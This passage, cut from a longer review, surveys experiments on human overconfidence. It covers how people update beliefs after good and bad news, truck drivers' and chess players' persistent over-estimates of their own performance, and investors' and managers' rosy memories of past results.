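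In both experiments, the preference for good news weakened or disappeared when people's self-image was not at stake. But Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, found a different result among 326 people at New York University. Participants judged the chances of four events: two about dice, one about past temperatures and one about their performance on a maths and verbal quiz compared with others. For each event they received three clues, each true two-thirds of the time. Some also stood to win $80 if a particular event happened.

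Participants in Coutts's experiment gave more weight to bad news than to good news, and often did not change their answer at all. They did so for dice as much as for their own quiz results, so the pattern can arise where nobody's pride is involved. If Coutts had compared only people's beliefs about their own quiz with their beliefs about someone else's, the own-quiz beliefs would have looked unusually biased.

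Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Grossman and Owens asked people about their scores, while the others asked how they compared with other people, which leaves more room for excuses about how good everyone else is. Their feedback was also easier to use, since "within 2 of your score" is simpler than a clue that is false a third of the time. They also left out 12 stubborn cases, and when they added these back using an approximate method, people's reactions looked too weak and somewhat tilted towards good news. The method of paying for beliefs does not explain why Coutts disagrees with Möbius and colleagues, because both used the same one.

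Good news alone does not seem enough to bias people. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, a 2024 paper with more than 1,500 participants, tested whether people overly trust good news on matters such as cancer survival rates and found no such tendency. *Belief updating* likewise found none where only money was at stake. If people do favour good news, it is probably when the news concerns qualities they are proud of, and even there the experimental results are mixed.

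### First expectations

People who are learning about an ability for the first time may lean the other way. In *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs* (Schröder, Czekalla and colleagues, 2025), 99 people estimated things such as the heights of buildings and the weights of animals. Before each estimate, they predicted how they would rank against 350 students, for up to 6 cents. They then saw a result such as "better than 75%".

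The researchers had invented these results. In one category, 70% of them were better than the participant expected, and in another 70% were worse. Participants also watched another person do the task and predicted that person's results. The researchers described learning with a simple formula:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (result − old expectation)

The learning rate α is the share of each surprise, the gap between a result and what a person expected, by which they change their expectation. For participants' own results, α was higher after bad surprises than after good ones, and the difference corresponds to rates of about 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. Someone who expects to beat 50% of the students would raise her expectation to 56% after a result of 70%, but lower it to 42% after a result of 30%. For the other person's results, participants learned slightly more from good surprises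 than from bad ones.

Participants who expected less of themselves at the start showed a stronger bias towards bad news, though the correlation was modest (0.23). In a second session within a day, the researchers secretly reversed the categories, so that people who had mostly seen poor results now mostly saw good ones. Participants changed their expectations much more slowly than before, and their confidence in them fell only slightly.

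Low first expectations could therefore last, which is one way people might keep underestimating themselves. Some of the slowing in updating is sensible, since someone who has already seen 20 results should give less weight to the twenty-first. Because the feedback depended on participants' expectations instead of their skill, the experiment cannot show whether anyone became more or less accurate.

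### Two years of truck drivers' forecasts

People get far more feedback at work than in a laboratory session. In *Worker overconfidence*, Hoffman and Burks (2020) followed 895 newly trained truck drivers at a large American firm for up to two years. Each week, the drivers received a question on the truck's computer about how many paid miles they expected to run in the next pay week. The researchers promised that the firm would never see the answers.

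At first, drivers expected about 500 miles a week more than they drove, an error of about 25%. After 100 weeks their forecasts were still 150 to 200 miles too high. Individual forecasts were too high in 65% of weeks and too low in the rest, because traffic, weather and the loads on offer made the miles vary.

The firm paid drivers by the mile, so drivers who misjudged their miles also misjudged their pay. A driver who expects 2,500 miles and runs 2,000 overestimates the week's pay by 25%, whatever the rate. At an illustrative 30 cents a mile, the early error would be $150 a week and the later one $45 to $60.

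To explain the slow correction, Hoffman and Burks fitted a model in which drivers revise their initial beliefs about their productivity over time. Their estimates imply that these initial beliefs were 674 miles too high. Drivers also behaved as if weekly miles were more than twice as variable as they were, so they dismissed too many poor weeks as bad luck. Forgetting poor weeks would have much the same effect.

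After 20 weeks of learning, the model's drivers give 38% of the weight to their experience and the rest to their starting belief, so their beliefs are about 420 miles too high. If they judged the variation correctly, they would give experience 77% of the weight and the error would be about 150 miles. After 100 weeks, the error is about 170 miles for the model's drivers and would be about 40 miles if they judged the variation correctly.

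Drivers may also have reported a target, or the miles they would drive in a week when everything went well, instead of the miles they expected to drive. Hoffman and Burks tested this at a second trucking firm, where they randomly offered some of 272 drivers up to $10 a week for accurate forecasts, and later up to $50. Neither offer significantly changed the forecasts, which were about 250 miles too high on average. The results are compatible with the $10 offer cutting forecasts by as much as 131 miles, about half of the average error.

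The survey data are a weaker point because drivers at the first firm answered only 28% of the weekly questions, and those who quit left the sample. The overestimate remained when the researchers looked only at drivers who stayed at least 75 weeks, and when they excluded those who never answered.

Drivers saw their own miles every week, but nobody told them how far off their past forecasts had been. At the second firm, the researchers told some drivers that truckers tend to expect too much. Those drivers' forecasts fell somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade.

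The firm gained from drivers' overconfidence. Drivers who expected 100 more miles a week were about 6% less likely to quit than drivers with the same actual record. In a simulation without overconfidence, the firm's profit per driver fell from $4,099 to $1,142, because more drivers left before repaying the cost of their training, while drivers were about 5% better off. The simulation assumes that drivers are not equally overconfident about the other jobs they could take.

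### Chess players who know their rating

Few people get clearer feedback on their skill than tournament chess players, whose official public ratings rise or fall according to their results and the strength of their opponents. Park and Santos-Pinto found that chess players forecast their tournament ranks too high. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) asked 3,388 players from 22 countries about their ratings. The players had an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience.

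Players reported their current rating, estimated their true ability and predicted the results of imaginary ten-game matches, according to Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn't necessarily dent people's overconfidence*. They put their true ability 89 points above their rating on average. The standard rating formula turns a lead of d points into an expected share of the points in a match:

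expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When d is 89, the share of points is about 63%, so a typical player expected about 6.3 points from ten games against an equally rated opponent, compared with the 5 their rating implied.

A rating can lag behind a player who is improving quickly, so some of these players could have been right. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the top-rated players were accurate. The overconfident players almost certainly knew their results but seem to have believed that the results understated their ability, much as Grossman and Owens's participants believed their slips did.

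### When accurate information reduces effort

Exact feedback can work well when the task stays the same, but it may also make people try less. In *Looking at the Bright Side* (Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018), 180 people in Bonn used a mouse to drag sliders to the middle of a scale, judging the position by eye and earning 5 cents for each correct slider. Participants placed about 40 of 220 sliders correctly but thought they had placed about 108, so they believed they had earned about €5.40 when they had earned about €2.

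The researchers classed 166 of the 176 people they analysed as overconfident. Their test allows for luck in the measured score, so a person with 40 correct sliders counts as overconfident only if her middle estimate is above about 51.

Half of the participants then saw their true results. Everyone went on to a second round of up to 20 screens and could stop after any of them. The figures below are for overconfident participants.

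| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Believed share correct, first round | 50% | 51% |
| Believed share correct, second round | 50% | 23% |
| Actual share correct, second round | 16% | 15% |
| Screens completed | 16 | 13 |

Feedback removed most of the error, far more than it did in Grossman and Owens's second quiz. These participants had seen an exact score instead of an imprecise one, and their second round repeated the same task. But they also completed about 19% fewer screens. Their accuracy fell from 18% to 15%, while the small fall in the other group could have been due to chance.

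Doing less after feedback can be sensible. A screen had 11 sliders and took up to 55 seconds. Someone who expects to get half the sliders right thinks a screen is worth about 28 cents, but at 18% accuracy it is worth about 10 cents. Disappointment could also have reduced effort, though people's beliefs about their accuracy predicted their effort, and knowing whether they had seen the feedback did not improve the prediction.

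The difference in effort is not large compared with the variation between people (p = 0.04). Many participants in the group without feedback reached the 20-screen limit, so the true effect may be larger. The effect may not hold in other settings. Nakamoto and Mori's typists did no worse after seeing their practice scores, perhaps because they were choosing a target rather than deciding when to stop.

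### How rational learners can stay wrong

If confident people work harder, their results may be a better or worse guide to their ability. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) shows that this can leave a group overconfident or underconfident on average, even when everyone reasons correctly and starts with an accurate belief.

In the model, a person's reward is effort times ability plus luck. She divides the reward by her effort to get a signal of her ability, and then averages that signal with what she already believed:

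new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × signal

The weight w is larger when the signal is more reliable. Suppose two people both have an ability of 10, but early luck leads one to believe hers is 12 and the other to believe his is 8. The confident one works harder, so if luck adds the same amount of noise at any level of effort, her ability makes up more of her result and her signals are more reliable. If her w is 0.6 and his is 0.3, an accurate signal of 10 lowers her belief to 10.8 but raises his only to 8.6. Their average belief falls from 10 to 9.7, so the pair is now underconfident on average.

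Now suppose that working harder makes results much more erratic, so the weights are swapped. Her belief falls only to 11.4, while his rises to 9.2. Their average is 10.3, so the pair is overconfident. In Lemoine's model, people become overconfident only if the variance of luck grows faster than the square of effort. If it grows more slowly, they become underconfident. Either error shrinks as people see more results, but disappears completely only with unlimited experience.

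*A newly detected bias in self-evaluation* reports an effect in people that resembles the overconfident case. Participants responded less to feedback the more highly they rated themselves, which pushed their self-ratings up. This push was only about 1% as strong as the feedback.

Lemoine suggests that the truck drivers may have learned slowly for a similar reason. Hoffman and Burks's model leaves out effort, and if confident drivers work in ways that make their weekly miles more erratic, they would be right to read less into a poor week. This could explain why the drivers' error lasted, but it fits their early forecasts less well, because those were the least accurate, whereas Lemoine's learners start out accurate and drift into error.

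## Do people remember what they earned?

Feedback can correct people's beliefs only while they remember it. Someone who learned her exact result months ago may misstate it, even if she could look it up. Researchers who have compared memories with records have mostly found that people remember doing better than they did. They have had more trouble showing why this happens and whether it makes people overconfident.

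### Recalled results against the records

Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, asked investors to recall their own trades, then report the actual figures from their financial statements. In the first study, 411 Americans recalled the two investments that had affected their portfolios most in 2019. They remembered average returns of 44.1% and 40.6%, but their statements showed 39.8% and 33.5%.

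In the second study, 144 investors tried to recall the ten trades that had mattered most in the first half of 2020. They remembered an average return of 29.6%, but the ten biggest trades on their statements had an average return of 21.6%.

Two errors produced this gap. The investors forgot 39.7% of their losing trades but only 29.9% of their winning ones. They also overstated their returns on the trades they remembered, recalling an average of 30.6% compared with 27.0% on their statements. People who made one error were not clearly more likely to make the other. However, the investors typed in the statement figures themselves, and the researchers checked only two people's statements, both of which matched the figures entered.

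*Disposed to Be Overconfident* avoided this problem by checking survey answers against a Dutch bank's records. In July 2020, investors said how many stocks they had sold at a gain and at a loss in 2019, without looking it up, for €10 per right answer. The 415 people who reported any sales recalled an average of 4.22 gains and 0.82 losses, while the bank's records showed 2.17 and 0.73. Like the slot machine players who overestimated how often they had won, these investors mainly overestimated their gains.

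Some of that error may come from the method. The researchers left out people who reported no sales, including anyone who had forgotten all of theirs. They also counted a sale only if the records included the purchase, so some of the extra gains investors recalled may have been real. Mixed-up dates don't seem to explain the error. When the researchers added sales from the first half of 2020, the records showed 2.52 gains and 1.32 losses, so investors had still recalled too many gains, and now too few losses.

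Managers also misremember their results, even when their employer tells them their exact rank. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied 239 managers at a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter, the firm sent managers a full ranking, which senior managers discussed with them. About two months after one ranking came out, the researchers offered $1.50 to each manager who recalled their rank to within ten places.

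The top managers remembered their ranks accurately, but the others often made large errors, mostly in their own favour. Rank also determined a bonus, which was typically about 36% of base quarterly salary for the top fifth of managers and 13% for the bottom fifth. A manager who worked out an old bonus from a misremembered rank could therefore be far off.

### Three ways to get the past wrong

People may misremember their earnings because they lose or suppress memories that threaten their self-image, which is called selective memory. They may also forget and fill the gap with what they would have expected to earn. Or they may never have had an accurate figure, because they kept poor records or didn't add up the results at the time. These explanations lead to different predictions.

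| Explanation | Results people get wrong | Effect of asking straight away | Effect of paying more for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective memory | Mostly unflattering ones | Few errors | Fewer errors, if people can still reach the memory |
| Plain forgetting | Good and bad ones, with guesses close to expectations | Few errors | Little change |
| Poor record-keeping | Any they never worked out | Errors already present | Little change |

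The managers' errors look like selective memory, because if they had just forgotten their rank and guessed around the middle, the best managers would have guessed too low about as often as the worst guessed too high. But the same errors could come from plain forgetting by people who were already overconfident. A third of these managers predicted that they would finish in the top fifth in the next ranking. If managers with such a high opinion of themselves forgot their last rank and guessed, most would guess too high, and the best would be about right.

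Expectations can bias people's estimates even when the correct number is in front of them. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), 600 people estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds using a thermometer that was always right. The value could be anywhere from 50 to 250, with no unit, and participants were warned that the thermometer might be unreliable. Their first estimates averaged 14 to 18 below the reading, apparently because the high numbers seemed too hot for a room. A half-remembered payment should be even easier to adjust towards what seems plausible. The researchers also asked participants afterwards what their own average estimate had been, but they treat those answers as exploratory, and the question was not about pay.

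What people recall can also depend on the circumstances in which they are asked. *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of Chinese investors with their transaction records. Investors recalled their past experiences more positively when the market was rising. The researchers attribute this to rising prices reminding people of earlier rises, which could happen even if people had no wish to feel good about themselves.

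### Why bad news may fade faster

The managers' and investors' records can't separate these explanations, because people with good and bad results differ in other ways. Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, dealt with this by making feedback partly random. Participants in Bonn took a ten-question intelligence test and joined a group of ten. Each then learned whether they had beaten each of three randomly chosen members of the group, so two people with the same rank could get different feedback.

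Participants estimated their chance of being in the top half before the news and again afterwards. Good news raised the average answer by about 11 points, whether they answered in the same session or a month later. Bad news lowered it by 14 points in the same session but by only about 4 points among those who answered a month later.

Zimmermann then asked another 119 people to recall their news. Nearly all of them could do so 20 minutes after hearing it. A month later, when a correct answer paid €2, about 91% of those who had received good news recalled exactly how many of the three people they had beaten, compared with 50% of those who had received bad news. People who misremembered bad news tended to recall it as better than it was.

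Plain forgetting is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Half of the people with bad news got it wrong, so at least half must have forgotten it. If people forgot good news just as often, those who forgot it would have had to guess the exact number correctly about four times in five for 91% of the group to get it right. About 25% of people with bad news answered "I don't recall", against 4% of those with good news, although that answer earned nothing and any guess would have given them a chance of €2.

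A stock-picking experiment measured how much of the error appears before people have had time to forget. In Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2025), in *Investor Memory*, 229 people, mostly students in Hamburg, chose between a risky stock and a safe bond. They watched 12 results from the stock, for two seconds each, and then recalled how many were gains and how many were losses. Those who had chosen the stock made these average errors:

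| | Asked straight away | Asked a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 0.27 too many | 0.89 too many |
| Losses | 0.28 too few | 0.73 too few |

About a third of the later error was therefore already present at the start, probably because people had not kept an exact count. The rest appeared during the week. Gains averaged €13 and losses €3, so a typical investor with six gains and six losses would have earned €60 but, after a week, would remember earning roughly €14 more.

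Whether people were protecting their pride is less clear. In a second experiment, with 498 students, some chose between two stocks while others received one at random. After a week, those who had chosen remembered 0.36 too many gains, and those given a stock at random remembered 0.18 too many, which was not significantly different from zero. Gödker and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on having made the choice. But the delay seems to have raised the remembered number of gains about equally in both groups. Compared with people asked straight away, those asked after a week remembered 0.48 more gains if they had chosen their stock and 0.49 more if they had not, and the group that had not chosen started out remembering too few.

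People may also remember good results better because they enjoy thinking about them. Walters and Fernbach mention this possibility, and Conlon argues that such rehearsal can bias memory even when people are not trying to deceive themselves. Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar (2021), in *A (Dynamic) Investigation of Stereotypes, Belief-Updating, and Behavior*, gave people feedback on their verbal and maths skills and tested its effects again a week later. Gender gaps in confidence largely persisted, especially among people who had received bad news. Yet Coffman and colleagues conclude that motivated reasoning, or believing what one would like to be true, does not explain their results well.

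Paid sharing games could help separate pride from a general fondness for good results, because players earn more by being less generous. Zimmermann cites two studies in which people recalled their ethical behaviour more accurately than their unethical behaviour. Suppose a man keeps $8 of $10 and gives $2 to a stranger. If he protects his self-image by remembering that he gave $3, he will also remember earning $7, a dollar too little. If he just likes to remember making money, he should remember earning more than $8.

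### Paying people to remember

Paying people to judge their own performance accurately rarely helps, because they often lack the information they need. Payment may improve memory, though, if people still have the information and are avoiding it. Zimmermann therefore repeated the recall experiment with a much larger reward, and people remembered bad news more accurately, which suggests that they had been suppressing it and had not lost it. Bad news also had a more lasting effect on people's beliefs when they were told in advance that there would be a paid question about their rank a month later.

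In their second experiment, Gödker and colleagues raised the prize for getting every memory question right from 8 pounds or dollars to 50. A week after seeing the results, people remembered 0.36 too many gains with the small prize and 0.11 too many with the large one. Only the first figure differs significantly from zero, which the researchers interpret as a sign of suppression. But a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that a gap this large between the two figures would arise by chance about a third of the time if the size of the prize made no difference.

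A comparison within the same experiment supports the suppression account better. Gödker and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how prone people were to flattering self-deception. The larger prize reduced the number of extra gains remembered by 0.47 among people who scored above average, but made no significant difference among the rest.

### Do rosy memories cause overconfidence?

A small error in memory can be enough to change a decision. In the Hamburg experiment, the stock was equally likely to be good, with a 60% chance of a gain each time, or bad, with a 40% chance. After watching the results, the correct probability that it was good was:

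chance of a good stock = 1 / (1 + (2/3)^(gains − losses))

With six gains and six losses, the chance that the stock is good is 50%. Someone who remembers seven gains and five losses will put it at 69%. That mistake changes the best choice for the next round. The bond always paid €5.10, while the stock was worth €5.00 on average at a 50% chance and about €5.61 at 69%. Among people who decided after a week, 42% reinvested in the stock when the bond was the better choice, compared with 21% of those who decided straight away.

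Outside the laboratory, people who remember their results as better than they were also tend to be more confident. In Walters and Fernbach's study, investors who remembered their past returns as higher than they were, or forgot more of their losses, expected to beat the market by more. Huffman and colleagues found that managers with overly positive memories were particularly likely to predict too high a rank. Of all the managers, 48% predicted that they would place in a higher fifth of the ranking than a statistical model predicted from their past results, and 21% predicted a lower fifth. Managers with more than two years' experience were no more accurate than newer ones.

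These correlations don't show which came first. Overly positive memories may make managers overconfident, or overconfident managers may fill gaps in their memories with good results. People who like to impress researchers might also exaggerate both their past and their prospects. In *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, investors' recalled experiences explained their beliefs about the market better than their actual experiences did, but this would be true whether memories shaped beliefs or beliefs shaped memories.

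Reminding some people of their true results is a better test of whether faulty memory causes overconfidence. Walters and Fernbach recruited 366 investors through online forums and asked half of them to look up the returns on their two most important investments of 2018. The others looked up which sectors they had invested in. Investors who had seen their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points, against 9.2 for the others. They also asked for fewer trades (13.2 a month against 16.4) in a later study, which would give a few participants $500 to invest and charge them $1 per trade.

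Looking up returns reduced overconfidence by about a third, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false memory. Some investors may never have worked out their returns, in which case they learned something new instead of correcting a memory. Walters and Fernbach add that the exercise might have lowered people's self-image or made it harder to boast.

Gödker and colleagues ran a tighter test in which everyone had seen the same kind of information. In their third experiment, 487 people in Britain chose between two stocks and watched the results. A week later, they could bet up to 100 points that they had chosen well. Anyone who believed they had chosen badly should have bet nothing. Half of the participants could see the earlier results as they decided how much to bet. Among people whose results suggested that they had picked the worse stock, those without this reminder bet 46.3 points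 on average and those with it bet 31.5.

The difference of about 15 points is good evidence that relying on memory causes overconfidence. But remembering too many gains seems to explain only part of the difference. People without a reminder tended to bet 2.8 more points for each extra gain they remembered, and the researchers' estimates imply that someone who remembered the right number would have bet about 42 points. That is about 4 points below the group's average and still more than 10 points above the bets of people who could see their results. Memory errors may explain more of the difference than this, because a single question measures memory imprecisely. The reminder may also have worked by replacing a vague impression with a definite record.

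People can also become overconfident with the full record in front of them, if they judge themselves only by the stocks they have sold. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* reports an experiment with 602 people in which a computer sold winning stocks from some people's portfolios and losing stocks from others'. People whose winning stocks were sold put their chance of finishing in the top half of a group of ten at 61%, compared with 44% for those whose losing stocks were sold, although their final portfolios were worth about the same.

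The reminder experiments measured confidence while the results were on the screen or soon after people had looked them up. The effect of the reminders may not last, since Zimmermann's participants also lowered their opinion of themselves after bad news, but a month later that opinion had mostly recovered.
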